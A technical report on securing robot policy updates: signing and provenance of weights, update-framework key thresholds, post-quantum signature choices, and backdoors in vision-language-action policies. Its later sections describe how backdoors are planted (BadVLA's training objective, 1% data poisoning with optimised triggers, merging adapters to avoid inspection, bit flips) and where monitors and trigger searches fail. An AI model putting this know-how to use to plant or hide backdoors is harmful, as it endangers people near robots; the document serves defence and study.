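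For the imaginary arm, a record might show that the maker's training system produced weights 9c41, e07b and 22d8 from dataset 51d0, using code version 8be2, on 16 named machines between 3 and 5 December. If investigators later found poisoned recordings in dataset 51d0, the maker could look up every release that used it. CoSAI recommends signing such a record when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between.

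Developers disagree about whether the main signature should cover these records as well. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project's discussions, argues that it should not. People may want to add a security scan months after release, and with some file layouts each addition would break the original signature. But if the signature doesn't cover a record, an attacker can remove that record unnoticed. To prevent this, ralphbean proposes that users require certain records from certain signers. That works for a test report that every release must have, but not for a later warning about a flaw, because users can't require a warning they don't know exists.

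A provenance record is only as reliable as the system that signs it. An attacker who controls the training computers can have them sign a false record. The most direct way to check a record is to repeat the steps it describes and see whether they produce the same file.

### Rebuilding software and repeating training

For ordinary software, this often works. Liu and Tsai cite continuous tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, were byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt. Most of the remaining differences in such builds come from details like timestamps and folder names, which developers can remove or set in advance.

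Repeating a training run usually gives different weights because of rounding. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Training involves vast numbers of such sums, and their order can depend on the type and number of processors. Each small difference feeds into the next step. To reproduce the weights of a fleet that learns while it works, an auditor would also need every recording and the order in which the training system used them.

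Three projects from 2026 make exact checks more practical:

- *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose whole training run can be repeated bit for bit. Its makers released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat part of the run on a consumer computer. The price was speed: its main calculations ran several times slower than a standard version.
- *CertiSum* (2026) gets identical results from AMD and NVIDIA processors, and with different numbers of them, for training in a 4-bit number format. It is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training.
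- *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a graphics processor's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor needs to know only which graphics processor did the original work. This covers the main operation in training, but not a complete run.

An auditor who can repeat short stretches of a training run can check a random sample instead of the whole run. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 50 at random. If the maker departed from its record in 100 of the 1,000, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one departure. If someone swapped the weights only once, the chance is 5%. Repeating stretches doesn't expose poisoned data, because an honest rerun on the same data reproduces the same backdoor.

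### What a valid signature proves

If the imaginary arm's update passes the signature check, someone with access to the maker's key approved this exact list, and the files match it. The list includes the manifest, so the signer also approved this combination of weights, scaling, firmware and hardware.

The check doesn't prove that the manifest is right, because a signer who approves the wrong scaling file still produces a valid signature. It also doesn't show that version 42 is the newest release, or that the robot loaded these weights afterward. CoSAI notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. A maker can add a signed test score, but the signature shows only who reported the score, so someone still has to judge whether the test was good.

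### Who signs weights so far

NVIDIA was the first big adopter. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the signing tool's first stable release, in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. But the version released in October 2025 was still labelled "alpha", which normally means early-stage software.

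Other adopters were more tentative. Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls the result a prototype. IBM signs its Granite language models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai's examples of model signing were still Sigstore's tool and NVIDIA's catalogue, both from spring 2025.

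None of these accounts describes a robot maker signing its policy's weights separately from its firmware. Some makers may do so without publishing it, and others may sign both as one package. A single package can work well if its signature also covers the scaling and settings, but a maker that wants to change the policy every few days will probably want to sign the policy separately. A fleet operator should ask the maker which files its signature covers, and look for the scaling file first.

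## Protecting the keys and the delivery system

Even if a maker signs every file in a release, an attacker can still steal the secret signing key or break into the server. Robots may stay in service for ten years or more, so their maker should assume that at least one of these attacks will happen. A good design limits what an attacker can do with one key or one server, and lets the maker recover without sending a technician to every robot.

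### Stolen keys and tampered updates

The best-documented cases come from ordinary computers. In 2018 attackers put altered copies of an update program on the servers of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker. The copies were signed with two genuine ASUS certificates. The security company Kaspersky discovered the operation, which it called ShadowHammer, in January 2019, about seven months after it began. More than 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed the altered program, and Kaspersky estimated the total at over a million. The attackers were targeting only about 600 specific machines. The program did nothing visible on the others, which probably helped it stay hidden. ASUS could have had the certificates revoked, but had not done so when the story became public that March.

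Attackers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, and added their code before the company signed the product, so they didn't need its signing key. The tampered updates went out from March 2020, and nobody noticed until that December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in to its own systems. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the updates. It replaced its certificate and had the old one revoked in 2021, but revoking a certificate doesn't remove an intruder already inside a customer's network.

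A ransomware gang stole keys from MSI, another Taiwanese computer maker, in 2023. In the files the gang published, the security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks the first code that a PC runs, and the PC's chips permanently store the fingerprint of the approved key. MSI therefore could not revoke the Boot Guard keys on machines it had already sold.

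Requiring several people to sign each update with separate keys would have made the ASUS attack much harder. It would have done little to stop the SolarWinds attack, because every signer would have approved the same tampered file unless one of them had first rebuilt the software on separate computers.

### Four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework is a public specification for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software. Google's Fuchsia operating system uses a modified version, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

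The framework divides the power to sign among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

- **Root** lists the public keys that robots should accept for every role, including root itself, and how many signatures each role needs.
- **Targets** lists the files that robots may install, with their sizes and hashes. For a robot arm, these would include the weights and the release manifest.
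- **Snapshot** lists the current version number of every targets file. A maker may have several, as explained below.
- **Timestamp** gives the version of the current snapshot, and usually its hash. An automated process signs it again at short intervals, so it can expire quickly.

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because it signs so often. The specification advises keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline, for example in special hardware or on a separate machine.

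A robot first looks for a newer root file. It then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets file, checking each against the ones before it, and only then downloads the update. It also stops any download that exceeds the expected size, so a hostile server cannot fill the robot's storage with an endless file.

| Attack | What gives it away | Role that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A false update | The file's hash is not on the signed list | Targets |
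| An old update offered as new | A version number is lower than one the robot has already accepted | Timestamp and snapshot |
| An update withheld | The latest timestamp has expired | Timestamp |
| Pieces of different releases mixed together | The targets files do not match the versions in the snapshot | Snapshot |

The protection against withheld updates is weaker than the other protections. Anyone who controls a robot's connection can cut that connection, and the framework only ensures that the robot notices. The specification lets the maker decide how the robot responds. A robot arm that is holding something should probably finish its task and alert the operator.

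The check for mixed pieces shows only that the maker published these versions together. Whether they work together on this arm depends on the manifest and the maker's tests.

The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so a maker can have several targets files. The maker might let the policy team sign only files in the weights folder and a supplier sign only motor-drive firmware. Robots would reject any file that its signer wasn't authorized to sign, so a thief with the policy team's keys could send out a bad policy but couldn't change the safety controller. The maker can end a delegation by signing a new targets file without it.

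### A three-of-five threshold

Suppose the maker of 10,000 robots gives five people one release key each for the targets role and requires signatures from any three of them. Five other people hold the root keys, also with a threshold of three. The snapshot key is offline and the timestamp key is on the update server. The timestamp expires after one day, the snapshot after seven days and the release list after 90 days.

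A thief with one release key cannot get robots to install anything. Signing three times with the same key doesn't help, because robots count each key only once. When the maker discovers the theft, the root holders sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key, and each robot stops accepting the old key when it next checks for updates.

An attacker who controls only the online server cannot forge an update but can withhold real ones. The attacker keeps serving the current release and signs a fresh timestamp every day, so nothing appears out of date until the snapshot expires, at most seven days later. If the snapshot key were also kept on that server, the attacker could renew the snapshot too, and the robots might miss security fixes for up to 90 days.

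The thief could also sign a timestamp with an enormous version number, which is called a fast-forward attack. Robots refuse lower numbers, so they would reject the maker's genuine timestamps even after the maker recovered the server. To undo the attack, the root holders replace the timestamp key, and the robots then discard their stored version numbers.

A thief with three release keys can approve any policy, but robots will normally ignore it until a new snapshot and timestamp point to it. However, the specification allows a snapshot to list version numbers without hashes. If the hashes are missing, a thief who can also intercept a robot's connection could replace a new release list with a forged one that has the same version number. The maker can prevent this by including the hashes.

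If the thief also has the snapshot key and the server, all 10,000 robots could install the false policy within an hour, assuming they check for updates hourly. The root holders can appoint new release keys, but a robot under the thief's control may ignore those keys. Theft of three root keys is worse, because the thief can then appoint replacements for every role. Safe recovery from this is "nearly impossible", according to the specification. Technicians would probably have to repair the robots by hand. If each technician can restore 20 robots a day, 20 technicians would need 25 working days to restore the fleet.

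The benefit of the threshold is easy to estimate if thefts are independent. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen over the robots' lifetime. With a single release key, the maker has a 5% chance of losing control of its releases. With three of five, the chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

In practice, key thefts are rarely independent. A thief may get all five keys in a day if they are in one safe or on five devices with the same flaw. The signers should work in different places and use different equipment, and at least one should check the release on a computer that the build team doesn't control.

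### Uptane's two repositories

A car may contain dozens of small computers, and each car may need a different combination of software. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and Southwest Research Institute adapted The Update Framework to this problem. Their design, Uptane, is now a published standard. It lists attackers' goals, from reading updates and blocking their installation to interfering with a vehicle's computers and controlling the vehicle.

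Uptane uses two repositories, each with the four roles. The image repository holds all the software the maker has approved, and its most important keys are offline. The director repository chooses what each vehicle should install and signs its choices with online keys. The same arrangement would suit a robot whose main computer downloads updates for its motor drives:

1. The main computer sends the director a signed report of what each drive is running.
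2. The director chooses files for this particular robot and signs the list.
3. The main computer checks the list, then checks that the image repository has approved each file with the same hash and size.
4. It passes the files to the drives, which make their own checks before installing them.

An attacker who takes over the director can choose only among files that the maker has approved, but could still withhold a fix from one robot or pick two genuine files that don't work together. The image repository can reduce the risk of incompatible files by listing the hardware each file is for and the versions of other files it needs. An attacker who steals only the image repository's keys can approve a false file but still needs the director to select it.

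In full verification, a computer checks the signed files from both repositories. That may be too much for a cheap motor drive with little memory, so Uptane also allows partial verification, in which the drive relies mainly on the director's signed list. The main computer must still do the full check before it passes anything on.

An attacker who has the director's keys and controls the main computer can therefore install any firmware on a drive that does only partial verification. Control of the main computer is plausible in robotics, since Laflamme used UniBLEed to gain control of the computer that moves a humanoid. A drive that could injure someone should do full verification, even if that requires a more expensive chip. Partial verification is easier to accept for a status light.

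### Replacing a root key on a robot that has been away

A robot may spend two years in storage while its maker replaces the root keys several times. The Update Framework handles this by numbering the root files and requiring each new file to be signed with enough of the previous file's keys and enough of its own. If the robot trusts version 7 and the newest is version 10, it fetches versions 8, 9 and 10 in order, so the maker has to keep every old root file available. The robot can accept intermediate files that have expired, but not an expired final one.

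This works for lost and stolen keys as long as the thief has fewer keys than the threshold. It fails if, while the robot is in storage, someone finds a way to work out version 7's secret keys from its public ones. An attacker could then forge a version 8 and take over the robot when it reconnects. The owner would need a technician to install the new root file by cable before the robot goes back online.

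### Signatures that have to last ten years

Every signature scheme depends on a calculation that is too hard for attackers to do. RSA depends on factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve schemes such as P-256 and Ed25519 depend on retracing a long series of steps between points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could do both. ML-DSA, a newer US standard, is a post-quantum scheme, meaning that it is designed to resist quantum computers. It depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

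The security of hash-based signature schemes depends only on the strength of a hash function. In the simplest scheme, the maker signs a single yes or no by preparing two secret numbers and publishing their hashes in advance. To sign "yes", it reveals the first number, which anyone can hash and check against the published hash. Signing a 256-bit hash takes 256 such pairs, one for each bit. Reusing the pairs for a different message would reveal more of the secrets and allow forgeries, so each set can safely sign only one message.

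LMS, a practical hash-based signature scheme, combines many one-time keys under one public key, so the maker must keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. Restoring that record from an old backup could lead the maker to reuse a key. SLH-DSA needs no such record, but its signatures are larger and slower to make.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Resists known quantum attacks? |
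|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | No |
| P-256 | 64 | 64 | No |
| ML-DSA, highest level | 2,592 | 4,627 | Yes |
| LMS, about a million signatures | 56 | 1,772 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 | 7,856 | Yes |

The largest signature here is about a millionth of the size of a six-gigabyte policy, so signature size is no reason to avoid the newer schemes for signing policy weights. Size matters more for a motor drive with a few kilobytes of spare memory.

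### What changed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had studied the work beforehand. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. Against the smallest version of ML-DSA, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The panel expects the attack to improve, though it isn't clear whether it will ever become practical. The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, at the highest security level each application can support.

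Separate discoveries, still unpublished, may be more urgent for robots already in service. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency) and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They did not name the schemes, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He noted that the NSA, in an advisory issued the same day, told operators to look for these curves but still allowed RSA and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. He also believed that the attack runs on ordinary computers and does not require a quantum computer.

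Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because NSA guidance already favoured P-384 and RSA-3072 before the discovery. But other evidence supports Valsorda's reading. Mattke (2026), in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else*, reports that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that Chrome will keep trusting RSA-2048 in the same role, though experts had long rated it weaker than P-256. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. All of this evidence is indirect, but a maker would be unwise to put a new P-256 key into a robot now.

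RSA is only a temporary fallback. CyberScoop reported earlier that the US government planned to formally deprecate it by 2030, well within the life of a robot sold today. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. According to Soghoian, NIST also said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older schemes.

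The Update Framework is directly affected. As of 2024, its reference software defined three signature schemes: RSA, Ed25519 and P-256. The specification allows makers to add others, and a maker whose release keys use Ed25519 or P-256 should do so soon.

### Thresholds against a broken scheme

A threshold gives no protection if all five keys use the same scheme and someone breaks it. Every robot carries the five public keys, so the attacker can work out all five secret keys from them without stealing anything.

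Mixing schemes solves this. If two of the five release keys use ML-DSA, two use a hash-based scheme and one uses RSA-3072, and robots still require three signatures, breaking any one scheme gives an attacker at most two keys. The cryptographers' panel also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. The drawback is that each robot needs code for three schemes, which leaves more room for mistakes. A simpler design would require one ML-DSA and one hash-based signature on every release. Robots must require both, because if they accepted either one, an attacker would only need to break the weaker scheme.

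For root keys, which may sign only a few times a year, LMS is a good choice if the maker can protect the record of used keys. ML-DSA is better for frequent releases because it requires no such record.

### Keys fixed in hardware

When a robot starts, its processor checks the first code it loads against a public key, or the hash of one, that the maker stored permanently in the chip's fuses. This prevents an intruder from substituting another key, but it also prevents the maker from correcting a bad choice. Some chips have room for several keys and can retire a stolen one. However, a spare key doesn't help if the signature scheme itself is broken and the checking program is also permanent and can verify only RSA or P-256 signatures.

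NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) says organisations should be able to replace the cryptographic algorithms in hardware and firmware, among other things. The industry can't yet do this. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, October 2026) summarises a study in which the US research organisation MITRE found that post-quantum signatures were lagging behind post-quantum key exchange, the method two computers use to agree on a secret key.

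Security chips that hold a device's own identity key have a similar problem. Garrett notes that most chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. He argues that if breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong one on a disk.

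His argument makes sense for a key that identifies one device, but not for the maker's signing key. An attacker who spends a million dollars to break the key that 10,000 robots trust pays $100 per robot.

A maker that must use an old chip can reduce the danger by having the permanent key check only a small startup program. That program, which the maker can still update, checks everything else with ML-DSA. The robot's installer also requires an ML-DSA signature before it replaces the startup program. Someone who breaks the old key then can't send a false startup program through the update channel, and would need to open the robot or already control its software. Owners of robots that work in public places may still find the remaining risk too high.

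### Urgent fixes

Operators may object that this is too slow in an emergency. If a flaw lets attackers control robots near people, waiting for three people to fetch keys from safes could lead to deaths.

A threshold scheme, which requires signatures from several key holders, can be quicker than a single offline key. Suppose each key holder can sign within an hour 80% of the time. A maker with one key holder then meets the one-hour target 80% of the time, while a maker that needs any three of five meets it 94% of the time, because up to two can be unavailable. An automated online key would always be faster, but whoever took over its server could sign updates for the whole fleet.

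Signing is also rarely the slowest step. SharkNinja took more than four months to fix its vacuum flaw after tokay0 says he reported it, so an extra hour for signatures would have made no practical difference. The delay matters more when attackers are already taking over robots. The maker can prepare for this by having the key holders sign a fallback release that lowers the arm's speed or switches off Bluetooth. With Uptane, the director can assign that release to every robot in minutes, signing the assignments with its online keys so the key holders don't have to sign again. The maker should avoid creating an emergency key that works without the others, since a thief would look for it first.

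The objection is much stronger for fleets that learn while they work. No group of people could sign checkpoints as fast as *SOP* produces them, and The Update Framework forbids automated keys for any role that robots trust to approve files for installation. A maker could train continuously but release only one signed policy a day. If it still wants automatic releases, it should limit the automated key to signing weights for robots under direct supervision and keep the safety controller under the offline keys.

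## Looking for backdoors and poisoned training data

If someone plants a backdoor in the weights before the maker signs them, well-kept keys and a secure server won't help. Every signature on the release will be genuine, so every robot will install it.

A backdoor is hard to notice because most of the time it does nothing. Suppose part of a policy computes a hand's forward movement in millimetres as

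*a* = *g* + 200 × max(0, *t* − 0.9),

where *g* is the correct movement and *t*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely something in the camera image resembles a certain red mug. In ordinary scenes *t* stays below 0.9, so the second term is zero and the arm moves correctly. When the mug appears and *t* reaches 1, the hand goes 20 millimetres too far at every step. A real network spreads this effect over a great many weights, so there is no such formula to find. If the mug turns up by chance in one scene in 100,000, a maker that tests 10,000 scenes has only about a 10% chance of meeting it even once.

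An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the weights or the training code, either at the robot maker or at its model supplier. In a fleet that learns while it works, an attacker can also send false training episodes from the robots.

### Tampering with training or weights

Many makers start from a published vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They then train it further on their own tasks, which is called fine-tuning, and some pay an outside company to do this. *BadVLA* (2025) tests what a dishonest company could do. The attacker first trains the part of the network that processes images, making this quantity as small as possible:

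(drift on normal images) − *α* × (gap between normal and triggered images).

The drift is how far the network's internal response to normal images has moved from the original model's. The gap is how differently the network responds to the same image with and without the trigger, and *α* sets the balance between the two. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the network on clean data only. The rest learns its tasks properly, but its training never includes the internal signals that the trigger produces. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then veers off course and fails.

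An auditor who inspected only the clean data from the later training would find nothing wrong. Provenance records therefore need to cover every stage of training, including the supplier's.

The attack in *BadVLA* only makes a robot fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made robots carry out a different task chosen by the attacker, using hostile data in only 1% of the demonstrations. They optimised the colours, size and position of the trigger object, which in one test raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 86%. They trained the normal and hostile behaviour in separate adapters, then merged both into the main weights so that an inspector would find no suspicious extra file.

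In a further test on a real arm, the training data contained 200 normal demonstrations and 2 hostile ones for each of four tasks. When an extra blue cup was on the table, the arm put the cup on a plate instead of following its instruction in 46 of 80 trials. It failed its proper task in 72 of the 80. Without the cup, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a policy trained on clean data, a difference too small to make anyone suspect a backdoor.

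In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger share of hostile data to teach real robots dangerous movements, such as striking a teddy bear or hitting the table.

| Experiment | Policy | Trigger | Hostile share of data | With the trigger | Success without the trigger | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | OpenVLA | Coloured patch, mug or stick | No fixed share; training method altered | Robot fails its task in at least 95% of trials | About 96% (clean policy: 97%) | No |
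| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA | Checkerboard picture | 30% | Dangerous movement in 90–97% of trials | 73–93%, depending on the task | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | Added object | 1% | Attacker's task completed in 79% of trials | 93% (clean policy: 97%) | No |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | π0.5 | Blue cup | 1% | Attacker's task completed in 58% of trials | 60% (clean policy: 63%) | Yes |

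The trigger can be the arm's starting position rather than an object, as in *State Backdoor* (2026), so the camera image may contain nothing unusual. The hostile behaviour can also be very simple. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes an attack that makes a robot open its gripper whenever the trigger appears.

*AttackVLA* (2025) found that all existing backdoor attacks on vision-language-action models worked by poisoning training data. *FlipVLA* (2026) presented one that works solely by flipping bits, the ones and zeros that make up the model. A hash check would catch such a change in the stored file, but not one made in a robot's memory after the last check.

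Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, describes a demonstration from IROS 2026, a robotics conference, under a headline about a hacked humanoid stabbing a "human" hand. In the underlying paper, *MuTRAP* by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), the robot is an arm on a wheeled base, and the knife and hand are toys. The attackers altered a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that steers a language model as it turns a request into a list of steps. They did not alter the language model itself or a policy that produces movements. The demonstration is therefore no evidence about backdoors in policies, but it is a good reason to list soft prompts in the release manifest along with adapters.

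### False episodes from the fleet

In the 96-robot phone-packing experiment, each robot supplied about 102 episodes, just over 1% of the day's total. Huang and colleagues used that share of hostile data, so an attacker who took over a single robot could match it with false episodes.

However, Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who also controls the fine-tuning. They compared their method with GoBA, an older attack that used the same 1% of hostile data but ordinary training on the mixture. Under GoBA, robots completed the attacker's task in only 8–17% of trials, depending on the model, though they failed their own task in 73–94%. On one model, GoBA also cut success without the trigger from 97% to 82%, which a routine test would probably catch. With the plain data poisoning in *BadVLA*, the robot failed every task even without the trigger. These results suggest that someone who can only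 send in recordings will find it much easier to make a robot fail than to make it do a task they choose.

Collecting more training data from a larger fleet may not protect against poisoning as much as the robots' maker hopes. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) cites research that found that poisoning attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the training set. If the same is true of robot policies, a hundred false episodes could be as dangerous among a million as among ten thousand. Nobody seems to have tested this on robots.

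**Filtering episodes.** One defence is to remove false episodes before training, but people can't watch every episode, and a sample may miss the few false ones. In the real-arm experiment, a reviewer who watched 20 of the 202 demonstrations for a task would have had a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two hostile ones.

Software can look for recordings that differ from the rest, but some attacks change very little. The DropVLA attack changes the recorded action to "open the gripper" at chosen moments, so the video may still show a normal grasp. A maker could catch a crude version by checking that each recorded command matches the movement that follows it. This check would not help against *State Backdoor*, which uses a starting position close to the normal ones. None of these robot experiments measured how many hostile episodes a filter removes, so a maker that relies on a filter should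 plant some false episodes and count how many it misses.

A maker can also cap how much any one robot can change the policy. This is easiest in federated learning, where each device trains its own copy of a model and sends back only the changes. Suppose 95 honest robots each send a change of +0.01 for one weight, and a hostile robot sends −5. The average change is −0.042, so the hostile robot alone makes the weight fall instead of rise. If the maker limits every change to between −0.02 and +0.02, the average is +0.0097, and the hostile robot has almost no effect.

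The limit is less effective for a weight that matters only when the trigger is present. The honest robots never encounter the trigger, so they propose no change. The hostile robot proposes a rise of 0.02 each time, and the average rises by 0.0002. After 1,000 rounds the weight has risen by 0.21, even though the robot never exceeded the limit.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025), on the theory of backdoors in federated learning, cites many defences of this kind and many attacks against them. There are no comparable measurements for robot policies. In *SOP* and the 96-robot system, robots send recordings to central computers instead of training their own copies, so the maker would have to cap each robot's share of the training data. Such a cap fails if an attacker can invent robots, because 50 invented robots would have 50 times the influence of one. *SOP*'s open message queue would allow this. The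 maker should accept recordings only from robots whose identity it can check.

### Inspecting the finished policy

If hostile data gets through, the maker can still examine the policy before signing it. Comparing the new weights with the old ones reveals no more than it would for an honest update. Comparing behaviour is better, but it reveals a backdoor only if the test inputs include the trigger. In *BadVLA*, the network's responses to an image with and without the trigger had a similarity of 0.98 before the attack and 0.21 after it. A tester who had the trigger would notice this drop at once, but without the trigger the policy does its tasks almost exactly as well as before.

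**Searching for triggers.** A search program looks for a small change to the image that disturbs the policy in the same way in many scenes. Li and colleagues tested two such programs, which also try to remove any backdoor they find. The attacks still worked in 47–93% of trials, compared with 90–97% with no defence.

Their own method, Bera, checks each camera image as the robot works instead of trying to find the trigger in advance. It looks for patches that draw unusual attention deep inside the network and redraws them from their surroundings. This cut the attacks' success rate to 3–13%, and in tests of one model the robot completed its proper task in 74% of triggered trials. Bera did less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap that blended into the scene, and it has nothing to redraw when the trigger is the arm's starting position. Redrawing also creates a new danger near people, because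 Bera might mistake someone's hand for a trigger and erase it from the image.

**Detecting active backdoors.** *TMT* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what a policy's internal signals look like in normal use and raises an alarm when they change. Trained on three tasks and tested on seven others, it caught every run in which the *BadVLA* backdoor was active, 83% of GoBA runs and 74% of DropVLA runs. Another monitor also caught every *BadVLA* run but only 15% of GoBA runs, perhaps because a robot under GoBA's control moves smoothly towards a goal, so it doesn't look broken.

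In a small test on a real arm, TMT caught every GoBA run without a false alarm, but the simulations suggest two problems for a working fleet. With GoBA, the monitor gave false alarms in 8.6% of normal runs. At that rate, 10,000 robots each doing 100 tasks a day would raise about 86,000 false alarms daily. The monitor also uses an earlier incident on a familiar task to choose which layers of the network to watch. The part that doesn't depend on this choice caught only 15% of DropVLA runs on new tasks, so the monitor is most likely to miss the first attack.

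Retraining a policy on clean data mostly fails to remove a backdoor. In one set of simulated tasks, Huang and colleagues retrained their policy for 5,000 steps, and the attacker's success rate fell only from 86% to 73%. The policy's normal success rate also fell, from 95% to 90%. After retraining on new tasks, the *BadVLA* attack still scored between 71% and 100%.

Retraining works far better when the defender has the trigger. TMT runs a backdoored policy in matching scenes with and without the trigger, then trains a copy to do in both what the original did in the clean scene. Success with the trigger present rose from less than 1% to 92–96%, and normal performance barely changed. A maker that catches an attack should keep the robot's recordings, because they may contain the trigger needed for retraining.

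### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better tools will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into groups, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. It has separate proofs for testers who can only run a model and for testers who can also read its weights.

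If a defender can run the model but not inspect its weights, the attacker builds a signature check into it. The model treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the numbers in a loan application, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature, so the proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It applies to any classifier. But the attacker does not hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights might notice it.

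A stronger proof applies even when the tester sees all the weights and training data. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To tell these numbers from honest ones, the tester would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve, from the same broad family as the problems behind ML-DSA. The proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose random first layer stays fixed during training. A variant for another simple type of network relies on a different hardness assumption.

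These results apply only partly to robot policies. An attacker could add a signature check to a policy as well as to a classifier, but almost every digit of the signature must arrive correctly, and a cup on a table never produces exactly the same pixels twice. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make a backdoor tolerate some noise. Even so, it would be much easier to deliver the signature through a written instruction or a hijacked camera feed than through a physical object.

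The proof for testers who can read the weights doesn't cover a policy with billions of weights that all change during training. It's an open question whether such a backdoor could survive that training, and it would be unwise to assume that it couldn't. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later work on writing a hidden key directly into a model's weights.

Kaneko proved that a backdoor can't have this kind of cryptographic protection if it enters a model only through the labels on poisoned data, which is better news for fleets that learn from their robots. For a robot policy, the labels would be the recorded actions. If a training process can learn the attacker's rule from examples, the defender can use it to learn the same rule, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

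The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which a maker usually doesn't have before the first incident. The result also doesn't cover attackers who change the weights or the training code, so it offers no protection against a dishonest supplier.

A maker can guard against such a supplier by choosing the random starting numbers itself when it repeats a training run to check the supplier's work. If it reuses the supplier's numbers, it may reproduce the backdoor exactly and wrongly conclude that the model has none.

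Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to weaken a backdoor without finding it. The defender adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This works only if the trigger changes the input by less than a known amount, and a trigger such as a cup in the middle of the picture changes it a great deal. Huang and colleagues tried the simpler treatment of lightly blurring the camera images, and the attack still succeeded in 73% of trials.

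### Limiting harm without finding the backdoor

Some engineers would argue that the maker doesn't need to find the backdoor, because a separate safety controller can stop the robot from doing much damage. The controller can be a short program that people can read and test. It can block a dangerous command whether the cause is a backdoor, a bug or a bad camera. *SoK* also recommends hard limits at the control level.

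A safety controller is a very good defence against sudden, violent movements. The energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 5-kilogram moving part carries 10 joules at 2 metres per second but only 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The controller could enforce the lower speed whenever someone is within reach. Limits on force and position might also have stopped the robots that Li and colleagues taught to hit a table. However, none of the papers above reports testing a safety controller against a backdoored policy. The controller should also have its own keys, because it offers no protection if an attacker can change it in the same update as the policy.

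The controller cannot stop a robot from doing harm if its movements stay within the limits on speed, force and position. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the arm put the blue cup on the plate with an ordinary pick-and-place movement. If the cup had held drain cleaner and the plate had held someone's lunch, each movement could still have been within those limits. *TMT* also points out that individually plausible actions can combine into harmful behaviour.

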